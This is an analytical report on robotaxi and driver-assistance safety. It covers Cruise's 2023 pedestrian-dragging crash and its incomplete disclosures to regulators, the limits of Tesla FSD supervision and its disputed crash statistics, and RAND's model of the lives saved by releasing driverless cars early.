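In 2023 Waymo's main rival in San Francisco was Cruise, a local company that General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016. GM owned about 79% of Cruise and invested more than $10 billion in it over eight years, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). Cruise began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed it to run paid driverless rides in the city around the clock.

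Relations with the city were already bad. Smart Cities Dive describes complaints about stranded cars and erratic driving almost from the start of the paid service, and accusations that the cars got in the way of emergency vehicles. A week after the August permit, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis by a Carnegie Mellon University safety engineer. Cruise still hoped to expand, and the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on October 3 to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet. The night before, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the street.

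### The crash, second by second

Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent analysing the crash and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel examining Cruise's dealings with regulators.

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both set off across Market Street. A woman began to cross on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her. The table gives Exponent's timings, with some speeds that Koopman read from its graphs.

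| Seconds from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
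| +1.78 | The car stops on top of her | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A wheel-sensor check triggers another stop | slowing |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it compared those paths only with the car's own route and did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently, and the car eventually braked for an unidentified object in the road.

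Exponent concluded that a careful human driver would probably have hit her too. People typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken about another second. Exponent also calculated that the car would have avoided any contact if it had been commanded to brake 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point, so software that treated a person being hit in the next lane as a reason to brake would have had more than enough time. This makes it hard to accept Exponent's statement that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

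### Why the fallback dragged her

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and a milder response, such as pulling over. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had made contact, which the software worked out from its last tracking data. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used for tracking had only the woman's raised leg in view, and it was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side collision and chose to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the edge of the lane was labelled wrongly on its map, so it drove on after standing still for a twentieth of a second.

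Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The design was inadequate, a kind of problem ISO 21448 covers. The software treated every unidentified object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, but its rules allowed the car to drive on after what it had classed as a side collision with such an object.

Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can be hit from behind or block an ambulance. San Franciscans had complained about stranded Cruise cars. Engineers call the goal a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman notes that the SAE definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over is safe if the software accurately detects what is around and under the car. The software is least reliable at this after a collision, when a person may be too close for the sensors to see, and here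 a collision triggered the manoeuvre.

A much simpler check limited the harm. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, which made the left rear wheel turn differently from the others, and the software stopped the car when it detected the mismatch. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Like the garage door program that monitors the load on the motor, this check did not depend on recognising people, so it still worked when the tracking had failed.

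Remote assistance could have prevented the dragging. Staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the woman flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote staff after any collision it detects, which in this case would have blocked a lane for a few seconds. He suspects that criticism of stranded cars led Cruise's engineers to favour moving over waiting, though he offers no direct evidence.

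### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. By the time the company began briefing officials that morning, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the company and left out the Nissan. The staff who met regulators planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

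| Audience | What happened on October 3 | When it received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed before the dragging, and staff did not mention it | That afternoon |
| DMV | Most Cruise staff say they played the full video, with connection problems; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | October 13 at the latest |
| CPUC | Cruise telephoned without mentioning the dragging; the two sides dispute whether it offered the video | October 19 |
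| City transport, police and fire officials | They watched the full video several times, asked about the movement and got a straight answer | October 3 |
| Journalists | They saw a shorter video and heard that the car had stopped immediately after the impact | Cruise did not show it to them |

Cruise left out the dragging even though its staff knew it was important. Notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA describe the car's movement as the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise's written report to NHTSA that afternoon didn't mention the dragging, although NHTSA asks for "post-crash details" on the form. An update a week later didn't mention it either. A paralegal drafted the first report, but Koopman cites messages in which a deputy general counsel and the communications director approved the text. Cruise added the car's movement in November, after GM urged it to.

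### Suspension, recall and a criminal charge

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16 into four incidents with pedestrians, two of which Cruise had not reported to the agency. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about how others in the fleet would respond to incidents with pedestrians, and that Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over had hindered the DMV's oversight. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and, on November 2, recalled 950 vehicles. Cruise said its new software would have kept the car stationary.

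The penalties were small for a company of this size. Cruise paid $112,500 in a settlement with the CPUC, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). According to the NHTSA order, Cruise had also found and amended four earlier crash reports that lacked necessary details, so the report on the October crash was not the only incomplete one.

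In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and meet conditions for three years. If it complied, prosecutors would not pursue the charge.

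That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The firm had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. On whether Cruise meant to mislead NHTSA in its written report, the admission is better evidence than the firm's finding. It is less clear whether Cruise meant to mislead the DMV at their meeting. Quinn Emanuel argues that Cruise is unlikely to have hidden from the DMV a video that it sent to NHTSA the same day. But one interviewee recalled hearing that a participant said afterwards, "we dodged a bullet".

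### Leadership, culture and money

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. More than 200 employees passed through a virtual "war room", which Cruise closed within a day, but nobody was in charge of what the company told officials. Staff reportedly abandoned the emergency playbook because it was "too manually intensive". The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but employees received no notice of it until 6:28. Some employees first saw the dragging when they played the video for officials at briefings.

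When engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". He resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

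Neither inquiry examined whether commercial pressure had made the cars less safe. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both excluded Cruise's wider safety practices from their reviews. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. According to the reports, GM had told investors that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible", at a pace determined by safety. They also record that on the night of the crash, executives who were seeking to expand in San Francisco wrote that they were "under siege" from bad press. This shows that they had growth in mind when they chose what to disclose, but not that anyone overruled an engineer to get cars onto the road sooner.

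### Released too early, or badly handled?

Koopman believes that Cruise removed its safety drivers too soon, apparently for business and publicity reasons. A safety driver would almost certainly have kept the car from moving off with a pedestrian underneath, and earlier trouble with emergency crews had given the company plenty of warning. His follow-up, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that the car had several ways to avoid hitting her.

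This was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but that distance is too short to prove much about safety. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 1.7 injury crashes with pedestrians over five million miles, and a roughly even chance of having one or none. Cruise's record is therefore consistent with its cars being no safer than an average driver or much safer.

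The design of the fallback is stronger evidence that the release was premature. Any hazard analysis for a driverless car should cover what the car does after hitting a person, even though nobody could have listed this exact sequence of events in advance. Cruise's design allowed the car to drive on without human input, based on tracking data that a collision was likely to make unreliable.

There is also a good case that Cruise could have survived the crash as a company if it had handled the aftermath differently. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thinks the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Waymo has recalled its software repeatedly and still carries passengers on city streets. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, grounded the fleet and fixed the software, it might have been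 back in service within months. It would probably still have been suspended, since the DMV cited the car's behaviour as a separate reason.

### GM's withdrawal

The crash and the suspension did not directly end Cruise's robotaxi business. By September 2024 the company was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. But on December 10, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which is less than GM expected to save in a day.

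The lost time probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines. Waymo was expanding rapidly while Cruise had no driverless service, and GM would have had to keep spending for years to catch up. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that running and expanding a robotaxi business took "quite a bit of capital" (RetailWire, *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*, 2024).

GM moved Cruise's engineers to its work on driver assistance, chiefly Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. Super Cruise was then available on more than 20 models, and drivers used it for over 10 million miles a month. GM said it still intended to work towards fully autonomous cars for private buyers. According to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024), GM's withdrawal from robotaxis left Tesla as the only American carmaker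 pursuing them.

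## Tesla: from supervised driving to taxis without a driver

Waymo and Cruise put driverless cars into small areas and then expanded those areas. Tesla has instead sold driver assistance since 2015 for use on a wide range of roads, with the customer responsible for catching its errors. Since 2025 it has been removing the human supervisor.

Tesla has two main driving systems. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also changes lanes, turns at intersections and responds to traffic lights. Despite the name, FSD is Level 2 driver assistance like Autopilot, and Tesla now sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla's robotaxis run a version of FSD without a supervising driver.

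### Cameras and a single network

FSD relies only on cameras, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's cars also used radar until the company began phasing it out in mid-2021. Cameras are cheap, and human drivers also rely on sight. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar "a fool's errand", but DSHR's Blog (2026) points out that it is now standard on most Chinese electric cars. Relying only on cameras is a weakness because low sun or fog can affect several of them at once.

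In a modular driving system, one component finds the objects on the road, another predicts where they will go, and another chooses a path. In early 2024 Tesla replaced this arrangement on city streets with a single neural network that turns video into driving commands, and said it had removed more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. To train such a network end to end, engineers show it millions of clips of people driving and adjust all its parameters together so that its output moves closer to what the drivers did.

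End-to-end training keeps information that a modular design discards. For example, a list of objects with positions and speeds doesn't show that a pedestrian is staring at a phone. End-to-end training also avoids the need to write rules for difficult trade-offs. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gives the example of a large puddle that a car could avoid by briefly entering the oncoming lane. No one has a good formula for that decision, but human driving provides many examples to learn from. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) describes the approach as a bet that Tesla can enter more cities faster than Waymo, and notes that Wayve, which has a similar strategy, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days.

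The drawback is that an end-to-end network is harder to verify. The SMIRK team could test their pedestrian detector on its own, but an end-to-end network may not have a separate step that detects pedestrians. Tesla can train the network to draw the objects around the car as an extra output, but a correct drawing doesn't prove that the driving depended on it. After the Cruise crash, investigators could examine the software's detections, predictions and decisions separately, which is much harder to do with a single network.

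Retraining to fix one behaviour can also make another worse, which software engineers call a regression. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says that Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance, and asks the company to define the term. Because there are fewer intermediate results to check, Tesla's safety argument depends more on tests of the whole system and on the human driver.

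### What happens to the supervisor

Suppose a driver assistance system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 999 out of 1,000. The car crashes once every million miles. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable. The driver, with less to do, starts to miss one error in 100, and the car still crashes once every million miles. These numbers are invented, but drivers do pay less attention when they have less to do.

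In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that volunteers who used a Volvo's lane-centring system for a month were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the start. In a 2024 study by the institute, 14 people drove Teslas for a month, covering over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggering 3,858 attention warnings. They learned to time their responses so that warnings didn't escalate, rather than to watch the road. Both groups were small, but the crash evidence is consistent with these findings.

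NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes before closing the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot didn't check drivers' attention enough, given how much it let them do.

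Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings and checks. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing and owners could turn off part of the remedy.

### Errors that leave no time

A driver supervising FSD also needs time to react. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering about 2.9 million vehicles, with 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that drove through red lights, in some cases after stopping for them, or moved into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. NHTSA is asking whether drivers had any warning, since a driver who sees the car waiting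 at a red light has little reason to expect it to drive through.

The other major inquiry concerns glare, fog and dust. FSD has a degradation detector, which is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver to take over. NHTSA identified nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system alerted the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

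The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla started work on an improved detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the glare problem, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it. That month the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the step that typically precedes a recall. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

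In July 2026 NHTSA demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title suggests the document is about Tesla's decision to drop radar, but the document isn't public and could concern something narrower. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted fewer false alarms, but the change is a strange choice because a distracted driver is more likely to miss a quieter alert.

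The same letter lists 15 public statements, with a question about whether they exaggerate what FSD can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a driver asked about texting at the wheel, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla's safety argument depends on drivers watching the road, so statements like these weaken the main safeguard.

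### Deaths, verdicts and blame

Fatal crashes continue. A Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and Tesla's data show that driver assistance was engaged (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from federal records, parts of which the public can't read. The fact that a system was engaged doesn't establish what caused a crash. When a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman, the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

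Juries have reached different verdicts in similar cases. Tesla won two trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver had dropped his phone, bent to find it with his foot on the accelerator, and hit a young couple standing by a parked car, killing one of them. The jury held the driver mainly responsible but assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In doing so, the jury rejected the view that a warning to pay attention transfers all the responsibility to the customer. Tesla said it would appeal.

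In December 2025 California's DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of its driver assistance had misled buyers. Tesla avoided a suspension of its sales licence by changing the wording.

### How much safer is supervised FSD?

Tesla says that FSD is several times safer than human driving. In November 2025 it reported about five million miles per major collision (*Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). The advantage depends on the comparison group. The table divides the five-million-mile figure by the baselines Tesla published three months later (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, 2026).

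| Compared with | Miles per major collision | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| US average | 660,000 | 7.6 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 5.8 times |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.3 times |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because active safety features such as automatic emergency braking prevent crashes whether or not FSD is on. American cars are more than 12 years old on average, and many lack these features.

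Even 2.3 may be too high. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on and can take over when a situation looks difficult, so manual driving probably includes more of the hard miles. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active at impact or in the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, as Senator Markey's office points out in a letter. Tesla therefore counts a crash as manual if the driver took over eight seconds before impact, even if they did so because FSD was making a mistake.

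The US comparison also mixes definitions. Tesla counts a collision as major if airbags or similar restraints fire, but for the US average it uses crashes after which at least one vehicle needed towing, which can happen without an airbag firing. Federal data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla's do, so Tesla estimates that split from its own manually driven cars. Tesla concedes that these methods may skew the average in either direction. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman reviewed the claims and dismissed them as "marketing puffery".

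Critics' figures need the same scrutiny. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by a blogger who writes as Motorhead (2026), counts 950 crashes with airbag deployment in NHTSA's data on Tesla driver assistance from January to September 2026, 414 of them off the highway. Off-highway crashes had nearly tripled in a year. But FSD mileage also grew quickly, and its off-highway share rose from 36% to 42%, so a worse overall crash rate could partly reflect harder roads. If customers drove 20 million FSD miles a day throughout those months, as they did early in the year, 950 crashes would be one per 5.7 million miles. That is close to Tesla's own figure, so the weakness in Tesla's claim is more in the comparison than in the crash count.

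Tesla's older reports on Autopilot had a similar problem, because people used Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. The reported figures were also unstable. According to InsideEVs, Teslas driven without Autopilot went 955,000 miles between crashes in early 2024 and 1.51 million a year later. Human drivers can't have improved by more than half in a year, so something other than driving ability was affecting the figures.

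None of these comparisons shows how safe FSD would be without a driver supervising it. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 errors that would cause a major collision, a car that has one major collision every five million miles with supervision would have one every 50,000 miles without it.

By July 2026, regulators in the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had approved the supervised version of FSD, according to EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories. Tesla applied under a European Union provision for new technology that existing rules don't fit. *Article 39*, the evidence Tesla published for its application, claims 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It also reports 74% to 84% fewer activations of the emergency brake, which could mean that FSD avoids trouble earlier. But the brake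 uses the same cameras as FSD, so it also wouldn't activate for a hazard that glare hides from both.

In the first months, European customers drove 41.9 million kilometres on highways with FSD and had no collisions. Manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres, a rate that would produce about 8.6 over the distance driven with FSD. A count of zero can't support a ratio as precise as EVANNEX's claim that FSD is 8.5 times safer. By the 3/*r* rule, the collision rate with FSD was at least 65% lower, at 95% confidence. This is a good result for supervised highway driving, though the same doubts apply about when people choose to use the system.

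### Taking the monitor out of the car

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). These safety monitors could stop the car. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor.

The company's mileage figures count different things at different times.

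| Date | Total announced | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 250,000 miles | Robotaxis in Austin, with a monitor |
| July 22, 2026 | 380,000 miles | Robotaxis without a monitor |
| September 3, 2026 | 1 million miles | Robotaxis without a monitor |
| October 18, 2026 | 3.1 million miles | Tesla's first robotaxi safety report |
| December 2, 2026 | 10 million miles | "Autonomous" miles, not further defined |

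In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari could not tell whether the latest total includes supervised rides or testing. If it includes neither, the fleet must have averaged over a million miles a week since the October report, about three times its pace in the six weeks before that report. The fleet has grown quickly enough to make that possible, but a simpler explanation would be that the total includes supervised miles.

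In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. By mid-November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas, including 773 Cybercabs, while Waymo had 1,321 (IT之家, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*, 2026). A registered car doesn't necessarily carry passengers. Later that month the state listed 1,107 Cybercabs, but riders had logged only 518 (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). At the start of December, Cybercabs were operating in Austin and Dallas, and Miami was due to follow on December 10.

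Musk declared victory over Waymo in October, after Tesla's cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

### Counting robotaxi crashes

By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). A human safety monitor was on board for nearly all of those miles. Critics said the crash rate was three to nine times worse than that of human drivers, depending on the benchmark.

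| Benchmark | Miles per crash | Tesla's rate is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Human crashes reported to the police | 500,000 | 8.8 times |
| Human crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones | 200,000 | 3.5 times |
| All crashes Waymo had reported by autumn 2025 | 98,600 | 1.7 times |

The second benchmark and the calculation for Waymo both come from Electrek. The last row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, because it alone uses crashes reported under the same rule. With only 14 crashes, the gap between Tesla and Waymo could just barely be due to chance. But Waymo's cars had no monitor ready to intervene, and Tesla hasn't said how many crashes its monitors prevented.

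Outsiders could not judge how serious the crashes were, because Tesla had redacted every description as confidential business information. Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published theirs. Tesla also amended its report on a July 2025 crash five months later to add that someone had gone to hospital. NHTSA had already opened an audit into Tesla's late crash reports in August 2025. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault (NHTSA (2025)). More detail on the robotaxi crashes seems to have become public by May 2026, when BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* counted 17 incidents, many of them caused by other drivers, and one hospitalisation.

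In July, Tesla's Elluswamy announced "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles of rides without a monitor (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The website Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of the same result, so the announcement proved very little.

The October safety report is much better evidence. Over 3.1 million miles in seven cities, Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes. If that estimate is right, a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of no injury crashes, and the result rules out with 95% confidence an injury crash rate above a third of the human one.

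The figures still warrant caution because Tesla compiled them and the service ran only from 6 a.m. to midnight, avoiding some of the late-night hours when crash rates are higher. About two-thirds of the miles came in the last six weeks. Motorhead also found five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's latest crash reports, so it is unclear how much help the cars need. The 3.1 million miles are just over 1% of Waymo's total, far too few to draw any conclusions about deaths.

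A crash record also depends on which driving it includes. Cybercabs had eight crashes in the two months after their launch, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened during driverless taxi service, at about 5 mph or less. The two that caused injuries happened at higher speeds in trials with a test driver, so a record of driverless rides could leave them out.

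In October 2026 NHTSA also began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

### Learning rare events from customers

Tesla's best argument for its approach is scale. If a certain kind of hazard turns up once in ten million miles, customers driving 20 million FSD miles a day would meet it twice a day, giving engineers about 60 examples a month. Waymo, at four million miles a week, would meet it about once every two and a half weeks. When a customer takes over, the car can also record what the network was about to do and what the person did instead. No test fleet with paid drivers could match this. If rare events are the main obstacle to driverless cars, a company that finds them faster could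 save lives sooner.

Tesla has made a stronger claim in public. In one of the posts in NHTSA's letter, the company says its cars cover a lifetime of driving every three and a half minutes, and concludes that "FSD can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone still has to find the strange scenario in the data, work out the right response, and check that the retrained network gives it.

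Tesla has had trouble with the first of those steps. It told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. If Tesla can't reliably find its crashes, near misses will be even harder to find because they leave fewer traces. More miles also can't supply what the cameras didn't record, such as a car hidden by glare, though at best they can train the network to detect when the cameras' view is obscured.

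The method also exposes people to the errors it is meant to collect. Customers agree to supervise the system, but nearby pedestrians and other drivers haven't agreed to take part.

### What Tesla has riding on it

Tesla's investors expect it to build a business much larger than selling cars. Its shares traded at 290 times earnings in July 2026, according to Live in the Future, so a long delay to driverless taxis would threaten much of the company's value.

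Musk's pay depends on the same product. In November 2025 shareholders approved a plan that could give him shares worth up to about $1 trillion over ten years. To receive all of them, he has to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet profit and product goals, including ten million active FSD subscriptions and a million robotaxis in commercial operation.

Tesla also has an obligation to customers who have already paid for self-driving. In October 2016 it said that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and it began selling the future capability as an option. The price later reached $15,000. In January 2025 Musk acknowledged that owners with an older computer would need an upgrade. The original promise becomes harder to defend each year that these cars still need supervision, and some buyers have already sold or scrapped theirs.

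The Cybercab commits Tesla further to driverless operation because it has no steering wheel. If the software isn't ready, Tesla can't sell it as a supervised car, as it can a Model Y. Tesla still plans to build Cybercabs in large numbers, with a new plant near Berlin that could make up to a million a year from 2029.

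## The pressure to widen use: investors, researchers and rule-makers

Money is one reason to release driverless cars early, but the most serious argument is safety. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, and if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, each year of delay means more deaths.

### The case against waiting

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises the best-known version of the argument, the report *The Enemy of Good* by RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They asked what would happen if regulators allowed the sale of driverless cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average human driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect.

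*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model that estimates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars. The model does not predict how fast the technology will spread or improve, so the user supplies those assumptions, along with others such as how much people will travel, how much safer ordinary cars will become and whether makers can upgrade cars already sold. Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations, and RAND describes two of them in detail.

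| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the model, early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 combinations, and in the short term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports an advantage of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Early release does better mainly because the cars learn from driving, and a small test fleet with safety drivers gathers experience slowly. A strict standard in the model therefore delays the improvement as well as the release.

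RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It says neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which was peer reviewed.

### Where the saved lives come from

A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same comparison. Assume that there would be 37,000 deaths a year without driverless cars, and that their share of miles and their safety both rise in a straight line to RAND's figures. The lives saved each year are then 37,000 times the share of miles times the improvement in safety. The total by 2070 is 777,000 for early release and 400,000 for waiting, a ratio of 1.9 to 1, as in RAND's example. (RAND's totals are higher because it assumes that travel will grow.)

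Only about 7% of the lives saved by releasing driverless cars early are saved in the first 15 years. The cars save 37 people a year when they do 1% of the driving and are 10% safer than human drivers, and more than 26,000 when they do 80% of it and are 90% safer. The number of lives saved therefore depends far more on how the cars improve than on how safe they are at first.

| Assumptions | Lives saved by 2070 |
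|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% by 2035 | 777,000 |
| Release in 2025, with the same pace of improvement | 660,000 |
| Release in 2035 at 90% safer, after supervised testing | 533,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, with no improvement | 89,000 |

If the early cars never got beyond 45% safer, releasing them early would do only as well as waiting until 2040. But the third row supports RAND's argument, because waiting for near-perfect cars would still lead to about 240,000 more deaths even if testing with safety drivers improved the cars just as quickly.

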